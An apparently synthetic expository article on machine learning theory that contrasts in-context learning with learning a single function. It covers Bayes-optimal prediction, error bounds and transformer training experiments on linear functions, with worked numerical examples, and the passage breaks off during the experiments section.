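# In-context learning and the learning of a single function: what differs, and what a trained model acquires

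## Two learning problems: one function, or many tasks

In-context learning is the ability of a trained model to predict better on a task as its input holds more examples of that task, while the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same. It became widely known through large language models, which can often translate a French word into English once their input contains a few translated pairs. In standard supervised learning, by contrast, training adjusts the weights until the model fits labelled examples of one unknown rule, and the trained model represents only that rule.

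The two learning problems are easy to confuse because both start from labelled examples and end in a prediction for an unlabelled input. They differ in what training stores in the weights, which determines what generalising can mean for each kind of model.

### Learning one function

The target function is the unknown rule that maps inputs to outputs. In *Learning One More Thing*, Thrun and Mitchell (1994) define the standard learning problem using two sets of functions. The first contains every function the target could be. For a robot arm, that might be the kinematic functions of all robots with three joints. The second is the hypothesis class $H$, which contains the functions the learner can produce, such as all neural networks with 20 hidden units. The learner receives a finite sample of input-output pairs from one target, possibly with noise, and must return a hypothesis $h$ in $H$ that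 is as close as possible to the target on future inputs. Thrun and Mitchell describe this as learning "a single target function", so we can call it single-target learning.

Two averages matter here. Let $D$ be the distribution that produces labelled pairs and $\ell$ the loss, a measure of how wrong a prediction is. The error on a sample of $N$ pairs and the error on fresh ones are

$$\hat{L}(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(h(x_i), y_i), \qquad L(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\ell(h(x), y)].$$

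Training lowers the first directly, and the hope is that the second comes down with it. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, gives the simplest guarantee. For a finite class of yes-or-no classifiers, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the two errors differ for every $h$ in the class by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|H|) + \log(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

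With 1,000 classifiers, 1,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, that comes to about 0.07. The bound has to cover the whole class at once because the learner picks $h$ after seeing the sample. Neural networks with real-valued weights need subtler tools, but these give the same kind of guarantee, which applies to new inputs from the distribution that supplied the sample and not to a second function.

### Learning from a prompt

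In the other problem, the thing to sample is a whole task, meaning one target function together with a distribution of inputs. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, gave the definition that much later work uses. Take a distribution $D_{\mathcal{F}}$ over functions and a distribution $D_{\mathcal{X}}$ over inputs. Draw a function $f$, draw $k+1$ inputs, label the first $k$ of them with $f$, and string everything together into a prompt:

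$$P = (x_1, f(x_1), \ldots, x_k, f(x_k), x_{\text{query}}).$$

The labelled pairs are the in-context examples, and the last input is the query. A model $M$ can in-context learn the function class up to $\varepsilon$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_P\,[\ell(M(P), f(x_{\text{query}}))] \le \varepsilon.$$

The average is over functions as well as inputs, so a model may fail badly on some functions in the class if $D_{\mathcal{F}}$ rarely produces them. The claim that a model "learns linear functions in context" is therefore incomplete unless both distributions are specified.

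To train such a model, Garg and colleagues minimise the error averaged over prompts and over every length of prompt. Writing $P^i$ for the first $i$ pairs followed by the next input, they choose weights $\theta$ to solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_P\left[\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{i=0}^{k} \ell(M_\theta(P^i), f(x_{i+1}))\right].$$

Each prompt thus supplies $k+1$ prediction problems, with the number of available examples ranging from 0 to $k$. At every training step, the experimenter draws a fresh batch of prompts, each with its own function, and updates the weights to lower this loss. Storing one function in the weights is of little use when the next prompt uses another. The loss falls substantially only if the model infers the function from the examples, or at least identifies which of the functions from earlier training produced them.

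Garg and colleagues note that the ability they define is a property of the model alone, however it came about. Training on prompts is one way to produce it. Someone could also write suitable weights by hand, and a language model trained on ordinary text might have the ability even though nobody drew any functions for its training. Testing the finished model shows whether it has the ability. In the degenerate case where $D_{\mathcal{F}}$ puts all its probability on one function, a model that has stored that function satisfies the definition while ignoring its examples, and the problem reduces to single-target learning.

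### An example with slopes

Suppose the target is y = 3x and the model is a single weight $a$ with prediction $ax$. Fitting it to the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6) sets $a$ to 3, so it outputs 9 for the input 3. Now the rule changes to y = −2x, and we have two examples of the new rule, (1, −2) and (2, −4). The model can't take these examples as input because it accepts only one number. It will keep outputting 9 for the input 3 until someone fine-tunes it, which means training it further on the new pairs. Fine-tuning changes $a$ from 3 to −2, so the model no longer fits the old rule.

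A second network has trained on prompts from many different slopes. Its input is the whole list (1, −2), (2, −4) and then the query 3, and it outputs −6 with its weights unchanged. Zhao writes out a calculation that would do this, the least-squares estimate of the slope from two examples:

$$\hat{w} = \frac{x_1y_1 + x_2y_2}{x_1^2 + x_2^2} = \frac{-2-8}{1+4} = -2, \qquad \hat{y} = 3 \times (-2) = -6.$$

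If the prompt contains (1, 3) and (2, 6) instead, the same formula gives 9. The weights have to encode something like the formula, but the slope appears only in the activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes afresh from each input. A real network need not use this formula. Without noise, dividing $y_1$ by $x_1$ gives the same slope, so we can't tell from correct answers on such prompts which of the two methods a network uses.

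| | Single-target learning | In-context learning of a function class |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of sampling | A labelled pair | A task: a function and the inputs for its prompt |
| What training selects | A hypothesis close to the one target function | A map from prompts to predictions with low average error over tasks |
| What the weights hold | The function (here, the slope 3) | A procedure for getting a function out of examples (here, a way to estimate slopes) |
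| Where information about a new function sits | Nowhere, until further training writes it into the weights | In the prompt and the activations |
| What "generalise" means | New inputs to the same function | New inputs within a task, new tasks from the same distribution, or out-of-distribution tasks |

The last row leaves out a good deal of disagreement, which arises because people use "generalisation" for three different achievements. The first is generalisation to a new input, such as predicting at 3 from examples at 1 and 2, and both kinds of learner aim at it. The second is generalisation to a new task from the same distribution, such as handling the slope −2 when no training prompt used that slope but the training distribution could well have produced it. The training objective rewards this on average. The third is generalisation to an out-of-distribution task, which the training distribution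 would produce very rarely or never. Examples are a slope of 500 when nearly all training slopes lay between −3 and 3, or a curve in place of a line. Such tasks have almost no effect on the training objective. A network that computes the least-squares formula would get the slope of 500 right and the curve wrong, while one whose procedure is accurate only for slopes of ordinary size could get both wrong.

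The answer −6 assumes that the function is a straight line. The curve $y = x^2 - 5x + 2$ also passes through (1, −2) and (2, −4), but its value at 3 is −4. Zhao points out that for any finite prompt, many functions agree on all the examples and disagree at the query, so the examples rarely determine the task without some prior expectation. Single-target learning has the same problem, which a person resolves by choosing the hypothesis class and the training method. For in-context learning, much of the prior expectation comes from the training tasks, so a network trained on straight lines will tend to fit a line to two points.

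### When a network counts as a learning algorithm

Low average error does not yet show that a model learns anything from its prompt, as the degenerate case makes plain. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, supply the missing condition. They consider any map that takes a dataset and a query to a prediction,

$$(\{(x_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}, x') \mapsto y',$$

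and count it as a learning algorithm if its predictions improve as the dataset grows. The condition covers gradient descent on a neural network, least squares, and a fixed network with the dataset in its prompt. It is also easy to test. Plot the error against the number of examples and see whether the line goes down.

Kirsch and colleagues sort models by whether they improve with examples and by which tasks they do well on. A model that does well on its training tasks from the start, but doesn't improve with examples or succeed on other tasks, has memorised the training tasks. A model that improves with examples, but only on tasks very like those in training, is doing task identification. If a model succeeds on unseen tasks without examples, they call this zero-shot generalisation. They call a model a general-purpose learning algorithm only if it improves with examples on both seen tasks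 and significantly different unseen ones.

Task identification can meet the criterion on the training tasks and still fail on new ones. A network trained only on the slopes 3 and 5 would select 5 when given the example (1, 5), and its error would drop. Given (1, −2), it may well select 3, the nearer of its two stored slopes, and output 9 for the query 3. A falling error curve on familiar tasks is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned a procedure that can handle new ones, and much of the research on in-context learning aims to distinguish such a procedure from task identification.

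### The transformer in brief

Most of these experiments use the transformer, the network architecture behind recent language models. It turns each item of its input into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which has two parts. The first part, attention, moves information between positions. At every position $i$ it computes a request $q_i$, an address $k_i$ and a content vector $v_i$ (the usual names are query, key and value, and this "query" is unrelated to the one that ends a prompt). It scores the request against the addresses at its own and all earlier positions, and outputs a weighted average of the contents:

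$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} \propto \exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}),$$

where the $a_{ij}$ sum to one over $j$ and $d_k$ is the length of the request and address vectors. The second part, a small feed-forward network, then transforms each position's vector separately. The matrices that produce requests, addresses and contents are weights, and they stay fixed after training. The proportions $a_{ij}$ change with every prompt. The position that holds the query can therefore draw on the labelled examples before it, in amounts that depend on what those examples are.

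### From learning to learn to GPT-3

The idea is much older than the transformer. Kirsch and colleagues trace the aim of discovering learning algorithms automatically, rather than designing them by hand, to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis. In the 1990s it was called "learning to learn", which is also the title of a volume that Thrun and Pratt (1998) introduced. In a survey of the field, Vilalta and Drissi describe the shortcoming that prompted this work: an ordinary learner carries nothing over from other tasks, so it produces the same hypothesis each time it runs on the same data.

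Early remedies were only partial. Thrun and Mitchell wanted a network to recognise a shoe in small colour images, and also gave the learner pictures of a bottle, a hat, a hammer, a can and a book. They used the pictures of these other objects to train a second network to judge whether two images show the same object. Its accuracy was 79.5%, or 67.0% when the object was the unfamiliar shoe (guessing gives 50%). They then used its output to guide the training of the shoe recogniser. This transferred knowledge between tasks, but learning the new function still meant training the weights of a new network.

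Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001), in *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, removed that last step. They used a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and updates an internal state as it goes. Each training sequence came from one function. At every step the network received the current input and the correct answer to the previous one, and had to predict the current answer. The answers came one step late because a network that received the current answer could copy it to its output. Ordinary gradient descent set the weights across many such sequences, and the network then learned a new function through changes in its internal state.

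For quadratic functions of two variables, they trained on 128 functions with up to 1,000 examples each, and reported that the resulting network could approximate any quadratic after 35 examples. The approximation can be loose, since they give an upper limit of 0.02 for the squared error at that point, which is a miss of about 0.14 on outputs that span 0.6. The average squared error over whole test sequences was much lower, at 0.00068. The test functions were new to the network but came from the same family as the training functions, so this was generalisation in the second of the three senses.

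The name "in-context learning" came with language models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, describes two nested loops. In the outer loop, training on a huge body of text adjusts the weights. In the inner loop, which the paper calls in-context learning, the model adapts to whatever task a particular stretch of text contains as it computes its predictions. Brown and colleagues typically put 10 to 100 examples in the prompt, whereas fine-tuning usually took thousands or more. Their model had to learn to do this from the repeated small tasks that text happens to contain, whereas Hochreiter and colleagues had built their training data out of tasks. Brown and colleagues left open whether the inner loop learns new tasks from scratch or recognises patterns from training.

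*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) points out that the inner loop may update differently from the outer loop's gradient descent, which produced it, and may favour different solutions. It also observes that a problem can be new to the inner loop even if the outer loop has already trained on it. For example, a network must still infer from the current prompt that the slope is −2, even if a thousand training prompts used that slope.

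### A strict sense and a loose one

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) use the term much more broadly. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, they propose that if earlier parts of a sequence help to predict later parts in a non-trivial way, a model trained on such sequences does a kind of in-context learning. This includes following an instruction, continuing a time series and working out which noun a pronoun refers to. It even includes repeating a vector that appeared earlier in the input, an ability they note can generalise to vectors absent from training. On their account, learning a function from labelled pairs is a narrow case in which every example is related to its answer in the same way.

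The loose sense of in-context learning is a poor basis for comparison with single-target learning, though there is a good argument for it, since language models plainly do all these things and may do them with shared machinery. One common measure of in-context learning in this sense is how much lower a model's loss is late in a document than early on. That difference can grow because the model has picked up the topic or the author's name, even if it has learned no function. In the strict sense, the prompt holds input-output pairs of one task, and the error on a query falls as the number of pairs grows. This sense suits the comparison better because both kinds of learner get the same examples of the same function and a new input to label.

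## Learning theory: generalising to new tasks, and the best possible predictor

A sample from one function contains no information about how functions vary, so learning theory needs a sample of tasks to support any conclusion about new ones. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, first published in a journal in 2000, Baxter (2011) worked out what such a sample can guarantee and how large it has to be.

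### Choosing a hypothesis class from many tasks

In ordinary learning theory, a person picks the hypothesis class before any data arrive. Baxter calls this choice the learner's bias. A class that is too small may contain no good hypothesis, while a very large one requires a very large sample. Baxter asked whether the learner could also use data to choose the class.

His model starts with an environment, which is a probability distribution $Q$ over tasks. The learner receives a family of hypothesis classes and a two-stage sample: $n$ tasks from $Q$, and $m$ labelled examples of each. It must return one class $H$ from the family. Writing $L_T(h)$ for the error of a function $h$ on fresh examples of task $T$, the error of a class is

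$$\mathrm{er}_Q(H) = \mathbb{E}_{T\sim Q}\Big[\inf_{h\in H} L_T(h)\Big],$$

the error of the best function in the class, averaged over tasks. Handwriting is one of Baxter's examples. Telling "A" from all other characters is one task, telling "B" from the rest is another, and a step that removes small rotations and shifts from the image helps with all of them. In an experiment he describes, he and Peter Bartlett trained a measure of distance between images on 400 Japanese characters and then used it, unchanged, to learn 2,600 others.

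Baxter's Theorem 2 compares $\mathrm{er}_Q(H)$ with its counterpart on the sample, which is the lowest error that any function in $H$ achieves on a training task's $m$ examples, averaged over the $n$ tasks. If $n$ and $m$ are both large enough, with high probability the error on new tasks exceeds this sample figure by at most a chosen margin $\varepsilon$, for every class in the family at once. So a class that contains good solutions to the training tasks will usually contain good solutions to new tasks from the same environment, though a richer family requires more training tasks for this to hold.

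The theorem guarantees only that the class contains a good solution. The learner still has to find it using examples of the new task, though it needs fewer of them because it searches one class instead of the whole family. The guarantee also covers only the average over tasks. If the best error in the class averages 0.02, up to one task in ten could still have a best error of 0.2. The constants are also very large. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 130,000 tasks even when the family holds a single class, so it is useful for showing how the quantities scale.

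The scaling is easiest to see in a network whose tasks share features. One part of the network turns the input into a few features, and each task then combines those features using its own output weights. Baxter shows that the number of examples needed per task is of order

$$O\!\left(a + \frac{b}{n}\right),$$

where $a$ grows with the number of features and $b$ with the number of weights in the shared part. If someone already knew the right features, each task would need only about $a$ examples. Ignoring all constants, $a = 50$ and $b = 10{,}000$ give these figures:

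| Training tasks $n$ | Examples per task | Examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,050 | 10,050 |
| 100 | 150 | 15,000 |
| 10,000 | 51 | 510,000 |

The tasks share the examples needed to learn the features. The figures for 1 and 100 tasks cover only future inputs to those same tasks, so the middle row does not show that a new task needs only 150 examples after the first 100. To cover new tasks, Baxter's bound also requires $n$ to be of order $b$, which only the last row satisfies. A learner that has trained on that many tasks needs about 50 examples of a new function, while one starting from nothing needs about 10,050. Baxter himself stresses the difference between covering the same tasks and covering new ones, and describes adjusting the bias to suit a fixed set of problems as "just ordinary learning" with a richer hypothesis space.

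Baxter's learner also returns only a class of functions, so a separate method, such as gradient descent on the output weights, must then pick a function from that class. Training an in-context learner selects the whole map from examples and query to prediction. That map determines which functions count as plausible, how to choose among them, and how far to trust a noisy example. Baxter notes that the way a learner uses its hypothesis class is also part of its bias, but leaves this out for simplicity.

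### The objection that this is ordinary learning

A sceptic could say that in-context learning is single-target learning with unusually long inputs, and so requires no new kind of learning. A transformer with fixed weights is one function from prompts to predictions, and training fitted that function to a sample by lowering its average loss.

The sceptic is formally right that the classical bounds apply. The finite-class guarantee given earlier requires independent observations but allows them to be of any kind, so each observation can be a prompt together with the right answer to its query. With 1,000 candidate maps and 1,000 independent prompts, the training error and the true error again differ by at most about 0.07. Current theory often takes this approach. Li and Yang (2026), in *Learning to Infer*, treat training on simulated datasets as a regression problem in which each input is a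 complete dataset. Seo and Kim (2026), in *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity*, count each training task's prompt and final label as one observation when they bound the error of a transformer.

But every learning algorithm, including least squares, is also one fixed function. So calling an in-context learner a function is no reason to deny that it learns. The description also leaves unanswered two questions that matter in practice.

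A guarantee about new functions requires many independent tasks, however many labelled pairs each one supplies. Suppose we have a million pairs. They could come as 100,000 prompts of 10 pairs, each prompt with its own slope, or as 10 prompts of 100,000 pairs. A million pairs from one function are a million observations for someone fitting that function, but the 10 long prompts are only 10 observations for a claim about new functions, and a model could fit them by storing ten slopes. With the same 1,000 candidate maps, the classical bound is about 0.007 for the 100,000 short prompts and about 0.73 for the 10 long ones, which is almost no guarantee for an error between 0 and 1.

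The other is that the fitted function is itself a learner, so a single figure for its error leaves out most of what we want to know. Two models can have the same average error over prompts even if one improves with every example and the other doesn't improve at all. Even an ideal model will often be wrong after one example of an unfamiliar function, so we can't judge a trained model without knowing how much of its error was avoidable.

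### The posterior mean

The floor follows from a short calculation. Suppose that tasks come from a known distribution, which acts as a prior over the target function $f$. A prompt $P$ contains $k$ examples and a query $x$. The examples make some functions more likely and others less, which gives a posterior distribution over $f$. If the model outputs the number $c$, its expected squared error on this prompt is

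$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-c)^2 \mid P\big] = \mathrm{Var}\big(f(x)\mid P\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid P]-c\big)^2.$$

Only the last term contains $c$, and it vanishes when $c$ equals the posterior mean. A predictor that does this on every prompt also has the lowest average over prompts, so the Bayes-optimal predictor under squared loss is

$$M^*(P) = \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid P].$$

In a simple task distribution, the slope is either 3 or 5, each with probability one half, and the labels have Gaussian noise of variance 1. For the query 3, the true value is either 9 or 15. With no examples, the best output is 12, which neither function gives for this query, and the expected squared error is 9. If the prompt includes the example (1, 4.5), the label is $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely under slope 5 as under slope 3, so slope 5 has posterior probability 0.73. The best output rises to about 13.4, and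 the expected squared error falls to about 7.1.

The form of the posterior mean depends on the task distribution. For a finite list of slopes, it uses their average weighted by posterior probability, and for slopes from a bell curve centred on zero, it uses the ridge estimate, which is least squares pulled towards zero. Training doesn't require computing either one. Li and Yang emphasise that their networks are trained only on simulated datasets and the parameters that generated them, and the loss alone makes the posterior mean the target. Zero-mean noise in the training labels doesn't change the target because, as Seo and Kim point out, it adds the same constant to every model's expected squared error. A different loss would change the target. When the task is to identify which of several statistical models produced a dataset, Li and Yang use the cross-entropy loss, whose minimiser outputs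 the posterior probability of each model.

"Best" here means best on average over the task distribution, but not necessarily on every task. If the slope is 3, a single-target learner that has already stored it outputs 9 and beats the Bayes-optimal predictor, which predicts a value between 9 and 15.

### Splitting the error in two

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, separate the error of any in-context learner into an avoidable part and an unavoidable one. Let $R(M)$ be a model's squared error against the true function value, averaged over tasks, prompts and prompt lengths up to the training length. Then

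$$R(M) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(M(P)-M^*(P))^2\big]}_{\text{Bayes gap}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f(x)\mid P)\big]}_{\text{posterior variance}}.$$

The proof takes two lines:

1. Write the error as $f(x)-M(P) = [f(x)-M^*(P)] + [M^*(P)-M(P)]$ and square it.
2. Average over $f$ with the prompt held fixed: the cross term is zero, because $M^*(P)$ is the mean of $f(x)$ and the other bracket is a constant. Then average over prompts.

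We can check this on the two slopes. After seeing (1, 4.5), a model that simply picks the likelier slope outputs 15. This is about 1.6 from the best output, so the model's Bayes gap on this prompt, the square of that distance, is about 2.6. Adding the posterior variance of 7.1 gives an expected squared error of 9.7. Calculating the error directly gives the same result, since the model is wrong by 6 with probability 0.27, and $36 \times 0.27 \approx 9.7$.

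The identity is classical, as Wakayama and Suzuki say, and holds for any architecture. It shows which error training can reduce and which requires more in-context examples. Training changes $M$, which appears only in the Bayes gap. Further training can't bring the error in the slope example below 7.1, because the prompt doesn't contain enough information to determine the slope, but more in-context examples will. On average, an extra example never raises the posterior variance, although a misleading one can raise it on a particular prompt.

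### How many training prompts, and how long

To bound the Bayes gap, Wakayama and Suzuki need a specific model. They use a transformer with uniform attention, which gives every example the same weight. The model computes $q$ features from each labelled pair, averages them over the prompt, and passes the average and the query to a second network. It trains on $n$ prompts, each from its own task, with $m$ examples in each. Up to constants and logarithms, the expected Bayes gap is at most

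$$q^{-2\alpha/d} + \frac{q}{nm} + \frac{1}{n}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of input coordinates plus one for the label, and $\alpha \le 1$ measures how smoothly the Bayes-optimal predictor changes when an example or the query changes slightly.

The term $q^{-2\alpha/d}$ is the error from approximating the Bayes-optimal predictor with finitely many features, and only a larger model reduces it. The term $q/(nm)$ is the error from fitting those features, and it shrinks with every additional labelled pair. The term $1/n$ depends only on the number of tasks. With 100 features, 1,000 training prompts and 10 examples per prompt, the last two terms add up to 0.011. Increasing the examples per prompt to 100 reduces this sum to 0.002, but increasing them to 10,000 still leaves 0.00101, because the $1/n$ term doesn't change. With 100 examples per prompt and 10,000 prompts, the sum is 0.0002.

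The bound is much less encouraging for inputs with many coordinates. If the number of features is set to suit the amount of data, the part of the bound that depends on $nm$ falls as $(nm)^{-2\alpha/(d+2\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 1$, halving that part takes 4 times as many labelled pairs when the input has one coordinate, and about 2,900 times as many when it has 20. This is an upper bound for a very general class of problems, and real tasks may be easier.

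Long prompts at least don't add to this difficulty. A generic network that took the whole prompt as one long vector might need a number of weights exponential in the number of examples, which Li and Yang call the "curse of sample size". Averaging over the examples avoids this, because when they are independent draws, their order carries no information and a short list of averages can replace the whole prompt. Li and Yang's network, which is not a transformer, also averages over the examples, several times in succession, refining its estimate after each pass. For models with a fixed number of parameters, they prove that the number of training tasks needs to grow only polynomially with the size of the dataset, and almost linearly under stronger smoothness conditions.

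Wakayama and Suzuki also measured the Bayes gap in a more standard transformer, with the GPT-2 architecture. They used a mix of linear and non-linear functions whose Bayes-optimal predictions could be computed exactly, and varied both the number of training prompts and their length. The gap generally shrank as either one grew. A formula containing both $nm$ and $n$ accounted for 91% of the variation in the gap, against 3% for a formula with $n$ alone and 2% for one with $m$ alone. The comparison favoured the first formula, because the experiment varied both quantities and a formula that ignores one of them could hardly fit well. Wakayama and Suzuki claim support only for the general form of the bound, not for its constants or exponents.

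Seo and Kim's bound has a similar division and adds a separate term for imperfect optimisation. Together the two papers give the following list of errors and remedies:

| Source of error | What lowers it |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the new function | More examples in the test prompt |
| A network too small to imitate the best predictor | A larger network |
| Too few training tasks to select the right map | More training tasks, and up to a point longer prompts |
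| Training that stops short of the lowest loss | Better optimisation |

Wakayama and Suzuki suggest that for large language models only the uncertainty about the new function remains, since the training text is practically unlimited. This seems premature, because a vast amount of text contains many tasks only if the function keeps changing across it, and more text doesn't remove the errors from network size and optimisation.

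### Several kinds of task, and shifted inputs

Training data often mix several kinds of function. Wakayama and Suzuki model this by first drawing a family, such as straight lines or waves, and then drawing a function from it. They prove that the posterior variance is at most the unavoidable worst-case error for the true family, plus a penalty for not yet knowing the family. The penalty falls exponentially with the number of examples. Suppose the true family makes up 1% of training prompts, so the odds against it start at 99 to 1, and one part of the penalty is proportional to $99e^{-k}$ after $k$ examples. That factor is 0.67 after 5 examples and 0.0045 after 10. In their experiment with two families, about three examples were often enough.

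Error within the family usually falls much more slowly, so the early and late parts of an error curve measure different abilities. A test with two or three examples mostly measures whether a model can recognise the kind of task. Wakayama and Suzuki draw this conclusion for benchmarks, and it fits the earlier warning that task identification alone can make an error curve fall.

The exponential rate holds only if each example provides, on average, at least a fixed amount of evidence against every wrong family. This condition can fail when families overlap. A straight line is also a quadratic with zero curvature, so a quadratic fitted to many points on a line predicts almost as well as the line, and further examples do little to distinguish the two. Confusing them adds little prediction error, but the model may never identify the correct family.

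Another of their theorems covers prompts whose inputs come from a different distribution than in training, while the functions and the noise stay the same. The Bayes gap can then change by at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the old and new prompt distributions, which is the least average distance that prompts from one must be moved to produce the other. The constant is larger for a model whose output is more sensitive to small changes in the prompt. The theorem gives only an upper bound on the change, so a given model may do much better, although Wakayama and Suzuki describe the gap as growing in proportion to the shift.

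The shift is a problem only because the model approximates the Bayes-optimal predictor. That predictor needs no adjustment for new inputs, since its posterior over functions depends on the examples in the prompt and not on how common such inputs were in training. Training pushes a network to match the predictor only over the range of prompts used in training. If all the training inputs lay between −1 and 1, the training loss did not constrain the network's output for an input of 5.

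### Near-optimal learners for particular problems

If training on many tasks teaches a network what the tasks have in common, the network should need fewer examples of a new function than any method that uses only the prompt. Magen and Vardi (2025), in *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification*, prove that this happens in a simple case. Each task has two clouds of points in $d$ dimensions, centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and each point is labelled by the cloud it came from. The noise has variance 1 in every direction. The centre $\mu$ differs between tasks, but it always has length $R$ and lies in the same $s$-dimensional subspace.

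Their model is a transformer layer with linear attention, a simplification that removes the softmax normalisation and here leaves one trainable matrix $W$. From $k$ examples it predicts the sign of

$$\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} y_i x_i\Big)^{\!\top} W\, x_{\text{query}}.$$

The average in brackets estimates $\mu$, because multiplying each point by its label puts all the points in the same cloud. Most of the noise in this estimate lies outside the shared subspace, and a suitable $W$ can filter it out, but a method that knows only the prompt can't.

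Up to constants and logarithms, the trained model reaches a small constant error with $s/R^4$ in-context examples. Any learner given only data from the new task needs at least about $d/R^4$, and even a learner given the subspace needs about $s/R^4$. With $d = 10{,}000$, $s = 100$ and $R = 2$, that is roughly 6 examples for the trained model and 625 for a learner given only the new task. In experiments with 500 dimensions, a 30-dimensional subspace and 20,000 training tasks, the trained model beat two standard methods that were not given the subspace and came close to one that was.

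The result has the same form as Baxter's bound, in that each new task needs few examples once training has learned the shared structure. Training itself takes about $ds/R^2$ tasks with about $d/R^2$ examples each, which in the example means 250,000 tasks of 2,500 examples. These requirements do not depend on the dimension $d$, as Magen and Vardi say, if the ratio of signal to noise, $R/\sqrt{d}$, stays fixed while $d$ grows. But $R$ then soon exceeds $d^{1/4}$, and by their account a single-task learner needs only a constant number of examples beyond that point. So where the trained model has a large advantage, the number of training tasks grows with the dimension.

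Magen and Vardi credit an earlier paper by Wu and colleagues, *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* (2024), which proved a bound on the number of training tasks for a linear attention model of the same kind. The newer results extend the question from regression to classification, and from linear functions to much broader classes.

Seo and Kim take on one of the broadest, in which the target is any sufficiently smooth function and the inputs lie on or near a mixture of curved surfaces inside a larger space. For a single surface of dimension $d$ and functions of smoothness $\alpha$, where larger values now mean smoother functions, the best achievable squared error with $k$ examples is of order

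$$k^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}.$$

Ignoring constants, with $\alpha = 2$ and 1,000 examples, this is 0.01 on a two-dimensional surface and 0.32 on a twenty-dimensional one. The rate doesn't depend on the dimension of the surrounding space. With several surfaces, the formula applies to each one using only the examples on it, and the total is the sum of the results, weighted by how often queries fall on each surface.

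Seo and Kim show that a transformer can reach this rate by writing down weights for one. The network estimates the orientation of the surface around the query from nearby inputs, then fits a polynomial to the nearby labels. The construction builds information about the surfaces into the weights. They then show that any network of the same size also reaches the rate if its training loss is close enough to the minimum and there are enough training tasks. The number of tasks that suffices grows polynomially with prompt length, and the exponent may be large.

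They also prove that, for the hardest task distributions, no number of training tasks improves on the rate, because even a learner that knows the distribution exactly has only $k$ examples of the new function. Easier distributions can allow a better rate. In the extreme case, the distribution contains a single function, which a model can store.

### What the theorems assume

These guarantees apply to models simpler than the transformers used in practice. Wakayama and Suzuki's bound on the Bayes gap requires every example to have equal weight. Ordinary attention computes its weights from the prompt, which Wakayama and Suzuki call the main obstacle to extending their proof. Magen and Vardi remove the softmax and train only a single matrix. Seo and Kim keep softmax attention, but their network grows with the length of the prompt.

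These papers also make favourable assumptions about optimisation. Wakayama and Suzuki assume that training finds the weights with the lowest possible training loss. Seo and Kim allow a loss slightly above the minimum but don't show that gradient descent gets that close. Magen and Vardi analyse gradient descent in the limit of endless training, which they can do because their simplified problem has no bad local minima. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for a deep transformer.

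The most restrictive assumption is that the test function comes from the same distribution as the training functions, apart from the allowance for shifted inputs and a change in signal strength that Magen and Vardi permit. Otherwise, the posterior mean for the training distribution is no longer the best predictor, and a model that matches it more closely may do worse. Suppose the training slopes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the noise also has variance 1, and a test prompt contains the example (1, 500). The Bayes-optimal predictor for the training distribution estimates a slope of 250. Repeating the example would gradually correct the estimate, which would reach 495 with 99 copies. If the training slopes had instead been confined to the range from −3 to 3, the estimate could never exceed 3, however many examples the prompt contained.

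## Training experiments on known function classes

No theorem guarantees that gradient descent will turn a deep transformer into a good in-context learner, but we can train one and measure its error. The result is easiest to judge when we choose the function class ourselves, because we then often know the lowest possible error. Garg and colleagues ran the experiment that most later work builds on, using the definition and training objective described earlier.

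### Linear functions of 20 variables

Their main function class is the linear functions $f(x) = w^\top x$ of 20 variables. They drew every coordinate of $w$ and of each input from a standard normal distribution and added no noise to the labels. The model was a transformer with the GPT-2 architecture, 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters. Training ran for 500,000 steps with 64 new prompts per step, so it covered 32 million functions, each in a single prompt. It took about seven hours on one graphics card.

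Garg and colleagues divide the squared error by 20, so a model that always outputs 0 has an error of 1. The Bayes-optimal predictor for this task distribution is least squares, using the smallest coefficients that fit when there are fewer than 20 examples. Each noiseless example gives one equation in the 20 unknown coefficients of $w$. Ten examples leave half of $w$ undetermined on average, so even the Bayes-optimal predictor has an error of 0.5, while 20 examples determine $w$ exactly.

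The transformer's error stayed close to that of least squares at every prompt length. It was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40, while least squares has an error of 0 at both. The posterior variance is zero from 20 examples on, so the transformer's remaining error is entirely Bayes gap.

Garg and colleagues also held the examples fixed and varied the query. Once the prompt contained 20 examples, the gradient of the output with respect to the query pointed almost exactly along $w$. So for queries of ordinary size, the model's output was close to the right linear function of the query.

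To speed up training, Garg and colleagues began with 5 active coordinates and 11 pairs per prompt, and added one coordinate and two pairs every 2,000 steps. The 20-variable model became about as accurate without this curriculum, but its loss stayed flat for a long time before dropping sharply. With 50 variables and no curriculum, the loss barely changed in all 500,000 steps. It is therefore a substantial assumption, in the theorems that make it, that training finds a nearly minimal loss.

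### Could the model have memorised its functions?

The model can't have relied on stored training prompts. In a test with 40 examples, the example inputs alone contain 800 random numbers, so no training prompt comes close to matching them. A more serious possibility is that it stored coefficient vectors from training and picked one that fitted the examples.

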